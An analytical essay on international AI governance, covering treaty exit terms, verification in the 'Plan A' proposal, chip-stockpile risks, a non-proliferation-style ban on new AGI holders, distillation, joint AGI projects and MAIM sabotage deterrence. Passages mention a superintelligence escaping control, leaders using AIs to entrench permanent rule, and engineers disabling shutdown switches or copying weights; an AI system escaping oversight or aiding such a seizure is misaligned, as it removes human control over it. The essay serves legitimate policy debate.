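A government needs to know how a limit would end to judge what it is giving up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms-control and environmental treaties going back to 1922 and found none that would end once a defined goal was met. They mostly set out how a country can leave before then. Nuclear arms treaties let a party withdraw over "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests, and the United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the treaty that restricted missile defenses, which had no end date. Other treaties ran for a fixed term. START, the 1991 agreement to cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, was to last 15 years and could then be extended. Neither kind of treaty had to define when the restricted activity would become safe, but most proposals for limiting AI expect development to resume one day.

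Finke finds that a condition for ending the limit is hard to verify if it reflects the real danger. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it does not depend on whether AI has become safer, and developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend its last years preparing to race. Progress in safety research is a more accurate guide, but rivals could argue endlessly about how much is enough, and companies would try to satisfy the condition's wording rather than its purpose.

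Other conditions for ending the limit would be easy to manipulate. If the limit ended after a period without serious AI accidents, someone who wanted to prolong it could cause one. If it ended when a global AI project began, any country whose participation was required could keep the limit in place by refusing to join. A council of experts could decide when to end the limit, but governments might refuse to sign if the council could overrule their own view of the risk.

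Finke proposes imposing the restrictions for five years while a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing them. The parties would have to approve these conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could also leave with four months' notice if, for example, an outsider was about to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken about four months. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would drop the right to withdraw.

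This arrangement postpones the hardest negotiation until the parties have some experience working together. But a government that regretted signing could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. A safer default would keep the restrictions in force until the parties agreed on something else, though it would make governments more reluctant to sign.

MIRI's draft is closer to that safer default. Its possible conditions for lifting the limit include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, and a carefully run global AI project. These would be hard to meet, and there would be no deadline to tempt companies to prepare for a race. They also leave much to judgment, so a country that thought it had met them could remain bound for decades because its rival disagreed.

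Plan A's timetable responds to the danger of waiting too long. Astral Codex Ten expects any deal to weaken with age and cites New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026. Hidden chips might eventually support a dangerous secret project, and better technology might let a university train an AI that once needed a data center the size of a city. These risks are good reasons to finish within a decade or two, but also to doubt the promise that the pause can last as long as alignment requires. If the problem were still unsolved in 2040, governments would have to choose between restarting with AIs they did not trust and relying on a deal that its own supporters had expected to weaken.

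### Rules, or only information?

Plan A has elaborate arrangements for each side to monitor the other and destroy its computers, but few for settling disagreements. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* cites an example from the scenario. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AIs that keep learning after their release. Chinese regulators think the method is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who threaten and shout at each other until China agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

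The essay objects that powerful countries already do this without a treaty, and that an agreement should narrow what they have to fight over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. Plan A expects governments to ban whatever most nations consider unsafe, with each nation's opinion weighted by its bargaining power. The essay sees no reason why that should produce wise decisions. A better procedure is also hard to find, because China would resist one that favored the United States, the United States would resist one that favored China, and neither would want a third country to cast the deciding vote.

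Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He argued that even without one, research transparency and the threat of destruction would be better than today's race. Kokotajlo has also compared the plan to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview, describe hundreds of officials from each government talking to each other constantly, as the Allied staffs did when planning the war, instead of signing a document and going home. The comparison shows that deeply suspicious governments can work together closely, but the Allies had a common enemy, and their cooperation ended soon after its defeat.

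The critic answered that the lack of rules would make the deal harder to sign. Each government would give its greatest rival the power to cripple its economy in return for protection from a danger that many of its officials might doubt. The rival might use that power for unrelated reasons. For instance, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by destroying both countries' data centers. The critic's argument seems stronger, because Kokotajlo's reply compares life under the deal with life in a race, but leaders first have to be persuaded to sign.

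The parties could answer part of the objection by agreeing in advance that a disputed method stays banned until both approve it. They would still argue over what to permit, but neither could start using a disputed method before the other agreed. MIRI's draft goes further by fixing numerical thresholds, although its two-member council could also deadlock over changing them.

Another critic, Séb Krier, made the opposite complaint, that Plan A settles too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* rejected this as a misreading. The plan leaves decisions about particular AI methods very open. It is much more rigid about where chips may go, and a government would find that part harder to revise after building its data centers abroad.

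### When the evidence is clear but leaders ignore it

Inspectors can find a violation and still fail to stop it. A commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum praised the plan's verification but argued that the people in charge could explain away whatever it revealed. A president who wanted to preserve the deal might accept a weak excuse for missing chips, while one who wanted to leave might treat an honest mistake as cheating.

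The best reply in Plan A is to publish the records. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that regulators may lack expertise or come under a company's influence, so it is safer to let outside researchers see the same records and reach their own conclusions. Publication would also make it harder for a government to suppress an awkward finding. But it does not force anyone to act, and it works best for training records, which routinely go online. Evidence from spies or informers, which may be the only evidence of a hidden project, would usually remain secret.

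Even honest leaders might not recognize a dangerous advance in AI. The critic who found too few rules in Plan A notes that radar can detect a missile launch, and both nuclear powers know it. AI has no equivalent alarm. The warning might come from a panel of experts who disagree, and a government would hesitate to destroy its own data centers on their advice. The parties could therefore define some violations in advance, such as blocking an inspection or exceeding a training threshold, and attach automatic penalties to them. Whether a new method is dangerous would remain a matter of judgment, so a politician's excuse would be harder to refute in those cases.

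Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspection cannot give either government a reason to keep accepting the deal as technology and the balance of power change. It also does not remove the need for trust, because the parties still have to rely on the first declarations of chips, the monitoring equipment and the people who judge disputes. The more frequent staff contact Kokotajlo describes could prevent some misunderstandings, but it would not restore a leader's interest in a deal that had become bad for the country.

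The system that lets governments monitor each other would also expose their citizens to surveillance. Plan A promises private conversations with AIs, but it limits the computing power available for services that keep no records, and it bans advanced open-weight models. If most business and politics passed through AI, officials with physical access to the data centers could learn almost everything. Kokotajlo replied that Plan A would still work tolerably with far more private computing and without the open-weight ban, and that surveillance could be worse if the race continued. But the privacy rules are easier to give up than the rules on chips, because a government has a strong reason to catch its rival breaking the limit and much less reason to protect that rival's citizens from being watched.

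### A pause that stores up a faster race

Plan A slows work on better algorithms but lets the world's stock of AI chips keep growing, partly because adding chips seems safer than improving algorithms. A large model that reasons in readable text is easier to supervise than a smaller one that reasons in an internal code people can't read. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, argues that the extra chips would make a collapse of the deal far more dangerous, and compares the plan to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with firewood.

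The size of the danger depends on how much faster AI research goes with more chips. Suppose ten times as many chips make it *k* times faster. If the stock has grown by a factor of 10^*m*, then

speedup = *k*^*m*.

Davidson takes *k* to be about 5, citing the project's own estimate, while Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a figure of about 3. In the scenario, the number of chips, adjusted for power, grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. For a leap to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2030, the formula gives these durations:

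| Year the deal collapses | If *k* = 5 | If *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that more chips cannot shorten every step, because some experiments take a week to show a result however many computers researchers have. The shortest figures in the table are therefore doubtful, although even a much smaller speedup would leave rivals less time to respond. A cheater could also benefit immediately from algorithms that researchers had published but governments had banned. Since Plan A helps more companies and countries reach the frontier, more of them would be able to start the race.

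Whether this is a serious drawback depends on how dangerous the race would be without a deal. Davidson points out that if the race would kill everyone with 99 percent probability, making it faster hardly matters. If the risk would otherwise be 10 percent, and a shortage of chips would have kept progress slow, Plan A could cause the disaster it is meant to prevent.

Davidson raised this problem with the authors before publication, and they responded by proposing to destroy the new data centers if the deal fails. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the plan could work without this fail-safe but would be riskier. Countries already at war might well fire missiles at each other's data centers even if no treaty provided for it. This is less reassuring if one government merely suspects the other of cheating and has to decide whether to begin the destruction.

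Davidson doubts that the threat of retaliation would deter cheating. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation, but here the same fear would discourage a government from punishing a cheater. The victim would lose its own data centers too. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheater could quickly rebuild, so carrying out the threat could mean wrecking most of both economies. China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the scenario, it has 20 percent of the world's computing power by 2040 and the United States has 35 percent. If both destroyed everything except the reserve chips that the plan allows, China's computing power would fall from over half of America's to a tenth. Because this would improve the American position, Chinese leaders might fear that Washington would use a false accusation as a pretext.

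Davidson suggests, as one remedy, letting highly reliable AIs order the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but the governments would have to rely on those AIs before the long pause had produced ones they were sure they could trust.

Another option is to reverse the plan's priorities by freezing the number of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. This would leave less computing power for a race, but better algorithms are easier to steal than data centers, and the AIs might become harder to understand. Davidson leans toward starting this way because governments could add chips later if the approach failed, but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. Plan A counts a similar design, with tight restrictions on chips and slower but continuing progress in algorithms, among about five plans that could compete with it.

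## The position that AGI holders should jointly stop others from building it

The United States and China could each refuse to slow its own research and still agree that no third country should build an AGI. A newcomer would be another possible attacker, and neither country could be sure whose side it would take in a crisis. A joint ban on newcomers would also be less demanding for the two countries than a limit on their own research. Neither would have to stop its own work or open its laboratories to the other, and most inspections would take place in countries too weak to refuse them.

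Terrorists are another common enemy of the AGI holders. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that the spread of AIs skilled at hacking and virology would make it easier for rogue groups to cause a catastrophe. Under the paper's plan, Washington and Beijing would each secure the chips, model weights and AI services in their own bloc, so neither would need to trust the other much.

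The AGI holders' common interest in stopping a newcomer weakens when the newcomer is an ally of one of them. France helped Israel build the reactor that made plutonium for its bombs, and China helped Pakistan with its weapons program. An American president might likewise prefer that Britain have AGI, and China would then have little reason to restrain its own allies.

### Sharing the wealth and watching for cheats

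Seth Herd's March 2025 version of the idea follows the example of Cold War rivals who cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and China would promise outsiders a share of the wealth from technologies that AGI invents, and use AI to look for forbidden projects and break into those projects' software.

Both countries are far ahead of most others in precision weapons and intelligence gathering. Herd therefore thinks they could enforce a bar on others building AGI, depending on how much intrusion and precise use of force the rest of the world would tolerate. Enforcement would get easier as the holders' AIs improved, but so would dominating everyone else. Herd also warns that the bar has to start early, and that it would be harder to enforce if AGI turned out to need little compute.

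An example with invented numbers shows how the inducement and the threat work together. Suppose a government would value an AGI of its own at 100, has a 30 percent chance of finishing one before the holders notice, and would suffer a penalty of 20 if they caught it. Trying is then worth

0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = 16.

A share of the benefits worth more than 16 should keep this government from trying to build AGI, provided that it loses the share if it tries. If it can steal or download most of what it needs, so that its chance of success rises to 80 percent, trying is worth 76. The holders would then have to offer nearly five times as much, or raise the penalty from 20 to 320. How much they must offer or threaten therefore depends heavily on how easily AGI can spread.

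### What the nuclear treaty achieved

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has rested on a similar bargain since 1970. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons. Every other member agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. In return, they could have civilian nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

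In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not account for the whole difference, because Kennedy was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, and many countries had other reasons to abstain. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection. South Korea and Taiwan ended secret weapons programs under American pressure. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before joining the treaty. Stopping other countries from building AGI would require something like the American guarantee, so each of those countries would have to believe that one AGI holder would protect it from the others.

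India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and all three built weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Refusing to join has not always brought a heavy penalty. In 2008, the countries that export nuclear technology agreed to sell it to India for civilian use, although India had kept its weapons and still had not signed. Iran may be the next to leave. Its parliament debated withdrawal in November 2026, after American and Israeli attacks earlier in the year, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Such attacks can delay a weapons program, but a government can also conclude from them that it needs the weapon.

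The world has so far survived these four failures, but a ban on further AGI development might have less room for error. A single newcomer whose AGI improved itself in secret could overtake the existing holders, whereas North Korea could never overtake the major nuclear powers with a few dozen warheads.

China's nuclear record is more encouraging. It tested its first bomb in 1964 and spent years condemning the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, but it joined in 1992. A rising power may object to an exclusive group only until it has a secure place in it. China might likewise oppose restrictions on the spread of AI while it is catching up and favor them once it has an AGI.

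### Weights that anyone can copy

Once one country has trained an AGI, another country that obtains the weights can skip the training, because a trained model is a file that can be copied. A nuclear bomb, by contrast, needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which every country that wants one has to make or obtain for itself.

Herd compares three earlier attempts to control a technology. Governments dramatically slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and moderately slowed the spread of missiles, but they failed to control cryptography. Cryptography is the worrying precedent for AI because it consists of information. In the 1990s, when American export law treated strong encryption as a weapon, the programmer Phil Zimmermann published the source code of an encryption program as a printed book, which foreigners could legally buy and scan.

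Holders can guard their weights against thieves, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government project plan in detail how it would respond to a theft. But companies also give weights away. Users can modify an open-weight model, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

The best open-weight models are close to the frontier. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses much the same method as Epoch AI, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights were released on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind by December 3. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on December 3. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the general lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

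If this pattern held when the first AGI appeared, the holders would have perhaps two to five months before someone published an equivalent. Both governments would have to ban publication before then and enforce the ban at home, and neither is close to doing so. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and rejected it. Chinese developers have a commercial reason to keep publishing. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) gives the example of Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3. Three days after the model's launch in July, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights would let other companies serve the model from their own data centers.

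A newcomer with a downloaded AGI would still need chips to run it. A government with 1 percent of a holder's chips could run roughly 1 percent as many copies, so control over the chip trade would remain useful even after the weights had leaked. But this advantage would shrink. Better training methods and better ways of using finished models may together multiply what a given set of chips can do by about ten each year. At that rate, a newcomer with 1 percent of a holder's chips could do in two years what the holder could do at the start. A holder that kept improving its AI would be far ahead again by then, but one that had accepted a limit might not be.

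### Learning from a stronger model's answers

When a company lets people use its model, a rival can train its own model on the answers, even if the company keeps the weights secret. This is called distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model made by Alibaba. They could then reuse the examples without paying OpenAI for more queries.

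On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies believe the companies extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers and sent requests by many routes to get around restrictions. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. They objected to the scale and the evasion, but conceded that distillation is a legitimate technique, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale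 AI Model Distillation Attacks* notes.

China rejected the charge the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson credited the country's progress to its own strength in technology. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The ministry had already claimed in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

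How much this matters for a bar on newcomers depends on how much distillation helps them catch up. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Holders could slow newcomers considerably by controlling who uses their models if the official is right, but if the other two are right, a capable country would close most of the gap without access to those models. Distillation can transfer selected skills to a smaller model, but it cannot reproduce everything the stronger model can do, and it does not remove the need for advanced chips.

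A country can become an AGI holder without overtaking the leaders, and a distilled copy of the previous year's AGI might be enough. China might therefore become a holder even if US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is right in arguing that Chinese companies can "never get ahead" because they distill.

Distillation also complicates the sharing of benefits. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members could receive reactors while inspectors checked that nuclear material wasn't diverted to weapons. The most valuable benefit AGI holders could offer is use of the AGI, but every answer it gives could help train another model. If whole countries used it daily, the holders would struggle to pick out the requests that served a secret training project. Sharing its products instead, such as medicines, cheap energy or money, would be safer. But the holders would then decide what the AGI works on, making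 the offer less attractive to governments that worry about dependence.

The American and Chinese governments have at least begun to discuss distillation. At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments. The two governments currently disagree because distillation mostly transfers capabilities from American models to Chinese ones. They might agree more readily if both had AGIs that third countries were trying to distill.

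### Merging the projects

A ban on others building AGI would be easier to maintain if the holders shared a single AGI project. They would have one set of weights to guard, and no member would need to race another. But there would no longer be a few separately controlled AGIs, and the outcome would depend heavily on who controlled the shared one.

Forethought's January 2026 note on world government argues that the first AGI project could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it. The project's builders must decide whose instructions the AGI follows when its written principles are unclear or need changing, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If the AGI soon leads to a superintelligence that no country can resist, the board's voting rules in effect become the world's constitution. Forethought therefore prefers a board that includes several democratic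 governments, so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian.

A companion note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), turns this into a draft treaty. It models the project on Intelsat, an international organization founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which already share intelligence or are essential to the chip supply chain. The project would hire one or more companies to build the AGI. Members would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP, 1,000 times the threshold in MIRI's draft.

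Votes would follow equity, except that companies could buy shares but not vote:

| Shareholders | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing, members or not | 10% |
| Later members and companies | 23% |

A simple majority decides most questions, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions, such as what principles to train into the AI or when to release a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders together have 67 percent of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed, and the United States can block any decision.

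If companies bought the whole 23 percent and only the remaining shares counted toward the threshold, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, slightly more than two-thirds. The only remaining check on it would be the need for consent from five other founders. The plain-English treaty at the end of the note mentions the two-thirds vote but leaves out the founders' consent, so a government that wanted to keep that check would have to insist on restoring it.

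This deal differs from Herd's. In practice, China, the second-strongest AI power, would have to accept the position of a newcomer. It could buy shares and is encouraged to join, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that easier. But because Forethought assumes that Washington would reject China as a founder, China would have only a minor vote in a US-dominated project. If it stayed outside and wanted the benefits, it would have to stop training frontier models, even though its companies are only months behind.

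A 2026 proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence is meant to include everyone. Its central body, an international organization for compute, would gather most of the world's most powerful AI hardware in a few monitored sites and develop AI there. Member countries would use the resulting AIs for approved purposes and share the technologies they invent. Quotas would gradually divide the computing power according to population and need, instead of preserving the American lead. The organization would begin with a strong executive, as the European Coal and Steel Community did in the 1950s when it put the coal and steel of recent enemies under common control. Countries would later regain control of more of their computing power.

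The proposal predicts that fear will eventually make governments want this, and suggests that Britain, France and other European countries start a coalition before then. Countries with larger populations would benefit from the quotas. The United States would give up the most because it has far more computing power than any other country, so it would have to conclude that racing was even worse.

### Permanent rule by a few

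A small group with the only AGIs might never give up its position. Its leaders could order their AIs to design successors that obey the same people and to pass that instruction on, so that even later governments could not undo it. Outsiders have reason to be suspicious, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise to negotiate disarmament is more than half a century old and all five nuclear powers it recognizes still have nuclear weapons.

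Forethought's main safeguard is to make the first arrangement temporary. Its draft treaty would replace the interim terms within five years of the first AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. Forethought argues that nobody today knows how to govern a world with superintelligence, and that people would design a better arrangement after more thought and with AI advice.

Intelsat shows that interim terms can be renegotiated. Its members signed interim agreements in 1964 and replaced them with permanent ones in 1973. Governments originally agreed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and the same five countries kept their privileged position. The AGI project seems closer to the treaty, because by the time of the new talks the AGI's controllers might have far more power than when they signed, whereas satellites did not make the United States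 strong enough to ignore its partners. The draft also treats an amendment as a major decision, so the United States could use its 52 percent to reject any terms that reduced its share.

### Most countries on the outside

The nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal contain slightly less than a tenth of humanity. Forethought admits that this is unjust to most people but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give anyone besides the United States a say. Its more contentious argument is that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing hundreds of millions of people multiplies the number represented by about 100 million, while extending it to all eight billion multiplies that number again by only about ten. Forethought also cites a survey covering 24 countries, in which 64 percent of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 percent in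 the countries most likely to join the project.

A farmer in Nigeria gains no representation from the first step, so the arithmetic misses what matters to that farmer. It also does little to reassure excluded governments. Forethought expects that some might steal model weights, neglect safety in order to catch up, or attack data centers if they feared subjection. Members would therefore offer outsiders benefits partly to protect themselves. Countries that neither train large models without permission nor attack members would receive part of the profits, paid access to the project's AIs, a fair share of newly valuable resources, and a promise that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke either condition would lose all AI-related trade.

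AGI holders can guarantee outsiders money more easily than sovereignty. In 1994, Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. An AGI holder's promise would be more credible if outsiders could punish a breach, but a successful bar on newcomers would deny them the most obvious means of doing so, which is AGI of their own.

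Voting rules cannot fully solve the problem either. Giving each country one vote would give each person in about 100 small countries at least 100 times the influence of an American. Giving each person one vote would encourage governments to increase their populations, perhaps with digital minds if those counted as citizens. Forethought therefore prefers fixed, weighted votes, but concedes that the weights could become badly unfair as populations changed.

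### Seizing the joint AGI

A would-be dictator would have to seize only one project if AGI were built jointly. The United States might take over the data centers on its soil once they held an AGI, or the project's managers might use the AGI for their own ends. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* lists internal power grabs among the emergencies that need a plan.

Under Forethought's draft, the AI's principles should prevent it from being loyal to any single person or country. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centers. Each founder would also hold part of the model's encrypted weights, if technically feasible, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock the model. Splitting the weights protects a stored model better than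 a running one, because a data center has to unlock the weights in some form to use them. Engineers who control the building might find a way to copy the weights or disconnect the shutdown switch.

The multi-sovereign proposal would let about 30 percent of the members, or any six out of 20, switch off computing hardware anywhere, although the exact figure is open. A low threshold makes it hard for a majority to protect a dangerous project, but it also lets a small bloc threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated dispute. Raising the threshold would make such blackmail harder but would also make dangerous projects easier to protect, so no percentage removes the conflict.

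If someone captured the organization and disabled the switches, individual countries could still fire missiles at the data centers, which the proposal would put in remote places to spare civilians. But only a few countries have suitable missiles, so most members would depend on those countries being willing to risk a war to stop whoever had seized the AGI.

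## The position that deterrence or a clear lead would work better than a treaty

A country that could bomb a captured AGI project could also threaten to bomb a rival's, without any treaty or shared project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect the leading AI powers to threaten each other in roughly this way, and think the threat could keep any of them from trying for dominance. Many American officials and AI executives would rather stay ahead. Neither group relies mainly on a negotiated limit.

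### Holding back for fear of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A government that sees a rival close to building a superintelligence will try to disable the project, because it is in mortal danger whether or not the rival keeps control. A rival that keeps control may be able to neutralize everyone else's nuclear weapons, and a superintelligence that escapes control could kill everyone. Each power can foresee that others would try to disable its project, so it holds back.

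The attacks would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers, and finally wider hostilities. Starting small would give the target a chance to back down. The clearest trigger for an attack would be recursive self-improvement, with thousands of AIs doing AI research on their own. To avoid misunderstandings, governments would tell each other what they would attack, keep data centers away from cities, and accept some inspection.

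MAIM resembles the fail-safe in Plan A, but the fail-safe enforces a treaty, while MAIM can exist without one. Unlike nuclear retaliation, a MAIM attack would come before the rival had finished building its AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. That precedent is not encouraging, because American and Israeli attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make it bargain the program away have not succeeded so far, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). China could also retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

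### Knowing when to attack

A government that relies on sabotage has to know how close its rival is to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two ways it could misjudge this. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and set off a needless attack. Or they might miss a new algorithm that mattered more than the chips. Something like the second mistake happened on a small scale in January 2025, when DeepSeek's cheaply trained R1 model surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

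Spying can make matters worse, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the work too. Each side would also have good reason to plant false information about how far behind it was.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, whether or not governments adopted MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to give governments leverage to demand inspections. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis, who also worked on MIRI's draft agreement, argues that this is circular. A government cannot credibly threaten to punish a project it cannot see, but it would see the project properly only after the threat had won it inspections. The government might instead have to threaten targets that have nothing to do with dangerous AI, which other countries would resist as blackmail. This problem is smaller while AI companies are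 easy to spy on, as Hendrycks and Khoja think most are, but it would grow if governments guarded their AGIs like military secrets.

### A line that nobody can see being crossed

AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, ask where China should draw the line if the United States advances gradually, since no single step may seem worth a war. Abecassis adds that automated AI research is about the last point when anyone could still respond. AI's share of that research may also rise so smoothly that no single day marks its full automation.

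Hendrycks and Khoja point out that most projections put months or years between full automation and superintelligence. They also argue that a threat doesn't have to be precise to work. American generals have suggested that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has yet brought down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, while officials could argue for months about how much of a laboratory's research its AIs were doing.

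This problem would be harder in a world that already had a few AGIs. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves consider "AGI" too vague a threshold for a threat. Every AGI power would own machines capable of the forbidden research, and might be able to break out just by giving them different work. The line would then have to separate two uses of the same machines in the same building. Abecassis would draw it much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute, which is easier to monitor. That would work better in a world without AGI than in one where the AGI powers had already built their data centers.

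### Attacks that succeed without a wider war

Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have. In war games about superintelligence, Abecassis has often seen the American and Chinese players sabotage each other's projects, which slowed progress but never stopped it. Mazarr, who works at the research organization RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

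Sabotage that only destroys the project may not deter anyone. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued that a government loses its project whether it gives it up or waits for a rival to wreck it, so it might as well continue. If, for illustration, dominance is worth 100 and an attempt costs 10, the attempt is worthwhile unless sabotage succeeds at least 90 percent of the time. If sabotage succeeds only 70 percent of the time, the attackers have to add a punishment worth about 29. They would have to inflict it on something besides the AI project, and Abecassis considers that far more likely to get out of control.

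Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could help even if the rival kept going. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions if it rejected every demand. They also think AI projects are vulnerable for now. The largest data centers cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers could not easily hide them underground. These are good reasons to expect a delay, but it would help mainly if governments used it to make AI safer or to negotiate.

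The target might also fight back. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American policy document left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and then their threat to attack an American project would be a bluff. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do. They argue that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that governments may come to see an attack on a rival's project as self-defense.

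Better security could make deterrence more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect important projects to become harder to sabotage quietly, perhaps because their own AIs will find and fix weaknesses. Missiles could then be the only way to stop a project. A government might fire on a data center because it wrongly believed that a rival was training its most advanced system there. Attacks that are more certain to stop a project will also look more like the start of a war.

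### Why one side might want a clear lead

A government that stays ahead does not have to trust its rival to keep a treaty or admit the rival's inspectors. If AGI brings a decisive advantage, the leader also determines who has that advantage. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both argued that democracies should develop AGI before authoritarian states do. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI first.

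Moving fast might even help with safety. Researchers can learn more about controlling powerful AIs when they have powerful AIs to study, and those AIs can do some of the research. A comfortable lead would also let a careful developer stop to fix a problem, which it might not dare to do with a rival only weeks behind.

Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could refuse to be deterred by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, hardening its data centers, and concealing its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. It would preserve the chance of using AI to make the world more liberal and democratic, which the United States would give up by accepting a balance of power.

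Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a narrower reason for staying ahead on November 20, 2026, after President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This argument is plausible because a stronger model can find weaknesses before a weaker one exploits them. But it supports keeping defenses ahead of China's hackers, a much smaller aim than dominating China.

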